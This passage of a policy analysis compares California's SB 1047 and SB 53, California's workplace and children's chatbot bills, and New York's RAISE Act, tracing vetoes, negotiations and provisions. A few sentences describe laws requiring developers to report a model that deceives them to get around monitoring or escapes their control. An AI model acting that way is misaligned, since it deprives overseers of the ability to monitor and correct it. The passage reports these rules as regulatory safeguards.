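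Newsom also wanted the rules to depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that SB 1047 instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The law firm Covington & Burling likened his approach to Colorado's. That approach works well for a biased hiring tool, which does harm only when an employer uses it to choose people, but it works badly for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general chatbot that other people use to write emails. Newsom's argument is more convincing about cost. Because the bill covered any kind of model, a company that spent more than $100 million training a weather forecaster would have had to write a protocol and pay an auditor, although its model could hardly help anyone build a weapon. An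 exemption for specialized models would have solved this, but it would have excluded the kind of model that Newsom feared the bill would miss.

Newsom's third objection was that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how fast AI capabilities and their dangers were growing. He pointed to work already underway at the U.S. AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their support was not data, though, and in 2024 experts disagreed widely about how likely the catastrophes the bill addressed were. But SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring test records, audits and incident reports. Under a voluntary system, companies decide how much of this evidence to disclose.

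Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and asked for amendments, as Polis had done with Colorado's bill that May. The audits and the largest penalties would not have begun until January 2026, so legislators would have had the whole 2025 session to make changes. But by vetoing the bill, Newsom kept the power to refuse any replacement he disliked, which Polis had given up by signing.

Wiener's complaint about the process is harder to answer. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill", and told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with him while the bill was in the legislature. If so, Wiener probably misjudged what Newsom would accept, as legislators do in Cameron's account of vetoes. He had spent August negotiating with industry and could not have known that Newsom would object to the bill's basic design.

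### Jobs and the "chilling effect"

Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, attributed the figure to a Forbes list. Newsom warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but economic harm was not one of his three main objections.

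Newsom had been more direct 12 days before the veto, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of AI, Bloomberg reported. He worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, and said that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. He also mentioned a duty to deal with the more extreme risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

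The figure of 32 companies shows how much California could lose but not how likely the loss was. Most companies on such a list probably never train a model that costs $100 million, so the bill would have placed no duties on them. Newsom himself credited California's lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, and SB 1047 would have left the first two alone. A company also could not easily have escaped the bill by moving to Texas, for the same reason as in Connecticut.

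The open-source argument is better. Many start-ups build products on models that larger companies give away. If Meta had stopped publishing its most capable models rather than risk a lawsuit, the law would have hurt those start-ups even though it did not apply to them. Newsom did not estimate how likely this was.

Newsom's reasoning also differed from that of officials in Connecticut, who thought their state too small to regulate AI by itself. California was large enough that no major developer could ignore it, and Newsom treated the industry's presence there as a reason for caution. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who lacked the technical expertise to predict the bill's effects may have heard many people in the industry warn of danger and decided that a veto was safer.

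### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also noted that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks. Li was an awkward choice because, according to Fortune (2024), she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

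The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless gave Wiener a good deal of support, although it took no position on any bill. The group published a draft in March, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version in June. The report recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it.

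The report rejected the idea that policymakers should wait for harm to occur. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do, and it counted simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence. It also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These safeguards were designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Newsom had his trajectory analysis within nine months of the veto, and it described growing risks.

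The report partly agreed with Newsom about size. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone, because more efficient methods quickly make any threshold outdated and because training compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model. A training threshold also misses the computing power used when a model answers questions, which had begun to take a larger share of developers' computing. The report recommended using compute, if at all, as an easily applied first filter for identifying companies that deserve closer attention. It was also wary of judging developers by company size, since small firms can build risky models, but accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to protect start-ups.

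The report was clearest on outside checks, describing transparency as often insufficient without verification and third-party risk assessment as essential. It also discussed legal protection for independent researchers, whom companies can ban for testing their products. It acknowledged that critics of the draft had called outside evaluation an immature field with few agreed standards.

### What SB 53 requires

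Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the working group had published anything, and amended it repeatedly as the group worked. The Assembly's 5 September amendments included the requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports (California Legislature, 2025). The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Wiener, who had complained the year before, thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

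The law relies on companies' own safety plans. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them and decides whether to release a model. It must also follow that framework, so the attorney general can enforce promises that would otherwise be voluntary. But the company writes the framework itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

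SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, while large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

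| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No test | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Updating the threshold | State agency, with the board's approval | Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
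| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or, for some harms, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes, for large developers |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to carry one out | No requirement |
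| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers must explain their approach to outside assessment |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus possible damages | $1 million per violation |
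| Protection for whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Both bills also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few respects. Its $1 million penalty applies even if nobody is hurt, for example when a large developer fails to publish its framework. SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53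 counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, and it has no minimum training cost, so it can cover a cheaper model than SB 1047 would have.

These additions do not make up for what Wiener gave up. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company can publish a weak framework, follow it exactly, disclose a serious risk and release the model anyway without violating SB 53. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release.

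SB 1047's duty of care would have let a court decide that a developer's safety policy was inadequate. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, described the bill's safeguards as mostly a requirement to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, which is a better description of SB 53.

### Which objections decided the matter

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 measured risk by size also applies to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it may not have been his main reason for the veto. SB 53 also does less than SB 1047 about the small, specialized models he had warned about, because it applies only to general-purpose models and its revenue test exempts smaller developers from most duties. The legislature wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *Governor Newsom's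 SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not mention the threshold.

Newsom also accepted duties in SB 53 that don't depend on whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. A large developer must publish a framework even if its customers use the model only for simple tasks.

Newsom's objection about evidence fits the outcome much better. He had asked for an expert report, received it, and signed a bill that followed some of its main recommendations. In his signing message he called the report a "roadmap". But the report doesn't account for everything Wiener removed, since it treated outside assessment as essential and SB 53 requires none.

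The two bills differed most in the cost and legal risk they imposed on developers. Wiener dropped the duty of care, the damages, the annual audits, the shutdown requirement, the board and the duties on computing providers. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, also notes that SB 53 was narrower than earlier proposals with a kill switch and third-party audits. This suggests that Newsom objected to the size threshold mainly because of the strict duties attached to it, and that his worry about driving away investment mattered more than his veto message implied.

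Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of some of the largest companies, which had spent millions of dollars on a last-minute campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* presented the law as more favorable to the industry. Newsom's office introduced the signing by citing the size of the state's AI industry, as it had when it introduced the veto of SB 1047. Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeated the figure of 32 companies out of 50 and added that California had 15.7 percent of US job postings in AI in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent in Texas.

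### What Newsom's defenders can answer

A defender of both decisions could argue that a crude threshold is acceptable for light duties but not for heavy ones. If SB 53 wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to publish some documents. The same mistake under SB 1047 would have meant annual audits and possible lawsuits. This argument is consistent with the working group's view of computing power as a simple first filter, and it is the best way to reconcile the veto with the signature. It does not explain why the governor objected in his veto message that SB 1047 missed small models, since SB 53 misses them as well.

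Defenders can also point out that, in the year between the two bills, the evidence of danger had grown and the federal government had become less likely to act. In 2024 Newsom had cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. By September 2025 President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Newsom described SB 53 as a "blueprint" for other states in the absence of a federal framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* highlights this ambition, and New York later modeled its frontier law on the California text. A governor who hopes other states will copy a law has a reason to start with one that companies can easily follow.

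Newsom could not veto individual clauses of SB 53, so signing it did not mean he agreed with every line. He may still have thought the threshold flawed. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

A defender of SB 53 can justify its lack of an audit requirement by citing critics who told the working group that there were too few evaluators and standards. Those shortages would justify a later start date for audits, but SB 53 sets no date at all. Its lack of a shutdown requirement is harder to defend on principle. Newsom did not specifically criticize that requirement in his veto message, and in 2026 he revived shutdown rules by executive order. This suggests he objected less to shutdown requirements than to the liability and timing of the bill that first proposed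 them.

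## California: workplace and children's chatbot bills, vetoed and then narrowed

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed a frontier AI law by a year and led to a lighter one. He handled two narrower subjects similarly. On 13 October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, on software that disciplines and dismisses workers, and AB 1064, on children's chatbots. In September 2026 he signed a successor to each. The new workplace law is weaker than SB 7. The new chatbot law replaces AB 1064's ban with a softer duty but adds other requirements.

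### SB 7 and the veto of October 2025

SB 7, by Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, covered "automated decision systems", meaning software that makes decisions about workers or helps managers make them. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), employers would have had to notify workers and job applicants before using such a system, send another notice after using one to make a decision, and keep a list of the systems they used. Workers could have asked for the data behind a decision to discipline or dismiss them. Employers could not have relied solely on software to discipline, dismiss or "deactivate" anyone. A driver who is deactivated loses access to the app that provides the work.

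The bill's enforcement provisions were modest. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025), the penalty was $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could have sought it. Opponents objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In his *Veto Request* (2025), state senator Steven Choi complained that it covered low-risk software in businesses of every size, and decisions in which a human also took part. He also thought it unfair that unions could waive the rules in their contracts.

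Newsom gave three reasons for the veto, which the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) reproduces in full. The first was that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". This was a fair criticism, since an employer would have had to send the notices whether or not its software had ever harmed anyone.

Newsom's second reason was that some of the restrictions were too broad. The bill would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's primary input, and he thought ratings could help employers reward good workers. He wanted legislation to target unfair uses of ratings. But workers may find it hard to show that a rating is unfair, because they seldom know why a customer gave it.

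Newsom's third reason was that the California Privacy Protection Agency was about to introduce rules that would help workers understand how automated systems used their personal data. He wanted to see how well those rules worked before signing a new law. But the agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with its rules on automated decisions, so there was little to assess when he signed SB 7's successor in September 2026.

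The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto. CalChamber (2025) called SB 7's approach "sweeping" and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted" alternative.

MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) wrongly reported that Newsom had signed SB 7 and vetoed AB 1018, a bill on algorithmic discrimination. The Senate's file contains his SB 7 veto message, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) records that the veto stood on 2 March 2026. AB 1018 is not among the six technology vetoes that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji list, and they note that legislators held several bills over to 2026. AB 1018 was probably one of them, in which case Newsom never had to decide on it. MultiState seems to have confused several bills, since the same newsletter also listed AB 1018 as a newly enacted deepfake law.

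### SB 947: the narrower workplace law

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, sponsored by the state's labor federation. The early version kept much of SB 7. It would have given workers access to their own data and required a written notice after an employer used a system, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026).

Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, reports that SB 947 lost several provisions in the legislature, including an appeals process, a right for workers to sue to make an employer obey the law, and coverage of contractors. SB 7 had not let workers sue either, so SB 947 was stronger than SB 7 on that point when it was introduced, but not after it was amended.

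The loss of coverage for contractors probably matters most. California classifies app-based drivers as contractors, and they are among the workers software is most likely to dismiss. In his SB 7 veto message, Newsom had not objected to covering contractors, so McNerney gave up more than the governor had publicly asked for.

The signed law keeps SB 7's ban on relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss employees, a provision Newsom had not criticized in 2025. It requires notice only when an employer relies primarily on such software. This largely addresses his complaint about notices, because employers do not have to give notice merely for using a harmless tool.

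SB 947 is still broad in other respects. It applies to public and private employers of any size and covers statistical modeling and data analytics as well as products sold as AI, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). It also bars employers from using these systems to break labor or civil rights laws, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

The Assembly passed the final version 53 to 14, one vote short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to the Office of Senator McNerney. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) shows that the Senate agreed on 31 August by 29 votes to 10, although McNerney's office counted 28 votes in favor. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, his last day to act on bills.

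### The rest of the unions' package

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions wanted Newsom to sign. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes some of the other workplace laws he signed that day. Employers will have to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and they may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Another law bars them from predicting workers' emotional states or collecting data from their brains.

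These laws prohibit or require specific things, as Newsom had asked when he vetoed SB 7. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, quoted in Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, called them a "breakthrough moment" in a field with no rules, but said there was "much more to be done".

The two vetoed bills concerned health care. One would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI system's recommendation. Newsom signed AB 1979, which gives doctors and other licensed professionals the final say over patient care. A nurse who disagrees with the software can therefore cite the principle in AB 1979, but she lacks the specific protection against retaliation that would have made doing so safer.

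### AB 1064 and SB 243

The legislature sent Newsom two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. AB 1064, by Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering mental health therapy, and having sexually explicit interactions. The bill would also have let families sue.

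Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed the bill. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reports that the original version would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children. It would have required developers to classify their systems by risk and companies to get parents' written consent before training a model on their child's personal information.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He argued that the state could not prepare children for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

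Newsom's concern was reasonable because AB 1064 used the words "foreseeably capable". A chatbot that can discuss almost anything might occasionally say something harmful to a child, and its maker can foresee that. A cautious company might well have shut out minors rather than defend its product in court. Connecticut's legislators dropped similar wording from SB 5 in April 2026 and required preventive measures instead. But Newsom could have asked for that change while AB 1064 was still in the legislature. After the veto, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, was still trying to find out what he wanted.

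On the same day, Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by Democratic senator Steve Padilla. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Some child-safety groups considered SB 243 weaker than AB 1064, largely because these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company can avoid them by not finding out its users' ages.

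### The campaign against AB 1064

Technology companies fought AB 1064 partly on economic grounds. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the companies warned the bill would encourage them to expand outside California or even move their headquarters. Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, told the Los Angeles Times that their basic message was a threat "to hurt the economy of California." After the veto, his organization blamed industry lobbying.

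PYMNTS attributes the veto to Newsom's fear that companies would leave, but offers little evidence beyond the companies' warnings and the timing. Newsom's stated reasons concerned children's access to AI, though he may have had both concerns in mind. The warnings were also a poor argument against this bill because, as with SB 1047, a company that moved would still have been subject to the rule, so leaving could only have punished the state for passing it.

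In his veto message, Newsom promised to develop a bill in 2026 that built on SB 243. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, which would have let voters enact rules without the legislature or the governor. Other child-safety and civil society groups criticized the measure and the process, and the two sponsors dropped it. Legislators then used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

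The ballot proposal seems to have softened business opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) they called the bill an "important step in the right direction" and welcomed the debate's return to the legislature. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0. American Innovators Network objected to the costs for start-ups, while Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger.

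### What returned in September 2026

Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology on 10 September 2026. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. The table compares the three chatbot bills, using the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

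| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 243 (signed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule for children | No chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Disclosures and reminders for known minors | Risk assessment, and reasonable measures against listed behavior |
| Encouraging self-harm | Covered | Protocol for all users | Covered, with a crisis protocol |
| Encouraging violence, drug use or disordered eating | Covered | No rule | Covered |
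| Mental health therapy | Covered | No rule | Covered, except for federally regulated medical devices |
| Encouraging illegal activity | Covered | No rule | No general rule |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit interactions | Explicit images, and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Obscene or sexual abuse material, and simulated romantic interest |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety | Covered | Reminder to take a break every three hours | Time limits, and measures against flattery and pressure to return |
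| Lawsuits by families | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the child suffers actual harm |

SB 1119 therefore restores most of AB 1064's list of harms but changes the legal test. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably do one of these things, while SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent these harms. A company that takes good precautions can keep serving teenagers even if its chatbot occasionally fails.

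SB 1119 also addresses a weakness that child-safety groups saw in SB 243. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, so it can't avoid providing those protections by not asking. By default, children can spend no more than one hour per session and two hours a day with an operator's chatbots, and the chatbots can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also undergo independent child-safety audits, although Newsom had not accepted independent audits of frontier developers in SB 53.

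The bill became weaker over the summer. The July version would have required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Under the signed law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher omits the second option, describing the law as requiring companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The July version would also have sent audit reports to the attorney general automatically, but under the signed law the attorney general must have cause to request one.

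### Why Newsom signed in 2026

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised a new bill on children's chatbots. SB 1119 fixed the problem he had identified. By then a leading AI company also supported the bill, which made it easier for him to sign.

SB 7 is a harder case because Newsom had promised nothing. In February 2026 labor leaders from several states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, later called the nine bills "a floor" for protecting workers. Newsom told reporters at the signing that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The narrower text made SB 947 easier to sign, but he probably would not have signed it without the unions' pressure. Lorena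 Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, welcomed the law but said of SB 947, "It should be a stronger bill."

On 10 September Newsom also signed AB 1709, which suggests that his worry about total bans had limits. The law requires social media companies to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto because it thought the definition of "addictive" features was so broad that the law amounted to a ban. Newsom had objected to AB 1064 on similar grounds. He may think children need to learn to use chatbots but can do without infinite scroll.

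SB 947 and the main duties in SB 1119 take effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so companies will have several months to seek changes from the legislature and a new governor before they have to comply.

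## New York: the RAISE Act rewritten before signature

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace its entire text. In under two weeks, she changed it from a bill that would have barred unreasonably risky releases of frontier AI to one based on disclosure, a change that took California two bills and a year. Hochul and the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, are all Democrats.

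### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that reached Hochul, placed its duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The term also covered models that cost more than $5 million to make by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

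Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and, in detail, its testing. The testing would have had to cover whether people could misuse the model, modify it or use it to build another frontier model, and whether it could evade its developer's control. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, give the full version to the attorney general or the state's homeland security division on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

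Two clauses went beyond planning and disclosure. One required a developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the other barred it from releasing a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. As under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself. The attorney general could then have asked a court to stop the release or to impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

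Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division. Reportable incidents would have included the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Legislators had already weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier New York State Senate print required an annual independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It also made developers responsible for another person's misuse of a model if they had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". In the version they passed, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse had to be both foreseeable and preventable. Bores thought New York's labor law already covered most of what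 the whistleblower section did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law firm summary DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit among the law's requirements, but the passed text has none. By June, the sponsors had given up the audits, and their bill's main similarity to SB 1047 was its strictest rule, the bar on risky releases.

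### How Hochul used the calendar

New York's governor decides when a bill reaches her desk, so Hochul could wait until the end of the year. Opponents began lobbying her at once. On 17 June the trade association NetChoice asked for a veto. Writing for the association, Hedger (2025) argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and hold developers liable when others should be. Within a week, Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that technology groups also wanted her to veto bills on health data and addictive social media features.

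Hochul waited almost six months to ask the legislature to send her the RAISE Act. In September, during that wait, Newsom signed SB 53. Companies that wanted a weaker law than the RAISE Act could then ask New York to copy California's.

Governor Kathy Hochul requested the bill from the legislature on Monday 8 December, which gave her ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) put her deadline at 19 December, while Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a source who thought the ten days began a day later. Her request came with a draft chapter amendment setting out the changes she wanted in return for her signature. The draft replaced the entire bill with SB 53's text, almost word for word. It did not bar unsafe releases, capped penalties at $1 million,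 and applied the main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. One person who had seen the draft told Lapowsky that the message was "Take it or leave it", as reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into*.

Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, and City & State's sources expected a veto unless Hochul changed her position. Outside pressure then increased. On 11 December, President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The next day, more than 150 parents urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*).

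Hochul's veto threat was weaker than Lamont's had been in Connecticut, where a veto left companies with no new duties. In New York, the companies that mattered most would have to comply with California's SB 53 from January whatever she did, so a New York copy would mainly have let a second attorney general enforce the same rules. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the copy and vetoing the bill. Sponsors who share that view lose little by refusing the copy. Hochul also faced reelection in 2026, and a veto days after Trump's order would probably have looked like obedience to it.

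The two sides reached a deal within the week, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The deal kept SB 53's structure but made several of its duties stricter, so the supposedly final offer was negotiable. This fits the earlier account of veto threats, in which governors gain by sounding harder to satisfy than they are.

Hochul had signed the June text, and legislators had promised to replace it. Sponsors introduced the amending bill in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate, as S 8828, two days later. The second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). But the June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it in December. Read literally, its release bar and $30 million penalties were therefore law for eight days, until S 8828 moved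 the start date to 1 January 2027. Nobody was likely to enforce rules that were about to disappear, but if legislators had broken their promise, Hochul would have been left with the strict version.

### The two texts compared

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S 8828, repeals the entire June version and replaces it with a new one.

| | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | S 8828 (signed March 2026) |
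|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some distilled models | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
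| Bar on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Safety plan | Must be in place before release | Developer must publish a framework and follow it |
| State access to the unredacted plan | On request | No express right |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Risks from a developer's internal use of its models | No separate report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
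| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a violation | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing for penalties |

The change from spending to revenue matters most for young companies. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year. Under the June text it would have had every duty. Under S 8828 it must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but needs no safety framework. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to fine the start-up for ignoring those duties. A rich company that trains a powerful model for $60 million is covered now but would not have been before.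 MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is a fair conclusion about the current leaders.

Critics also objected to the loss of the distillation clause, which sponsors had meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one source told Lapowsky. But even with the clause, the June text would have imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a developer that made one good distilled model for $10 million would have been exempt.

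The removal of the release bar was a much larger loss. If a developer's own tests showed its new model giving expert help with a pathogen, and its safeguards kept failing, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release under the June text. Under S 8828, as under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of what it found but may then release the model, unless its own framework promises otherwise. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the law makes this a duty.

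S 8828 keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer events. Under the June text, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to report the theft if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under S 8828, unauthorized access to weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. As in SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury. A fast deadline is least useful after the damage is done, so the injury requirement defeats much of the deadline's purpose.

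### What legislators won beyond SB 53

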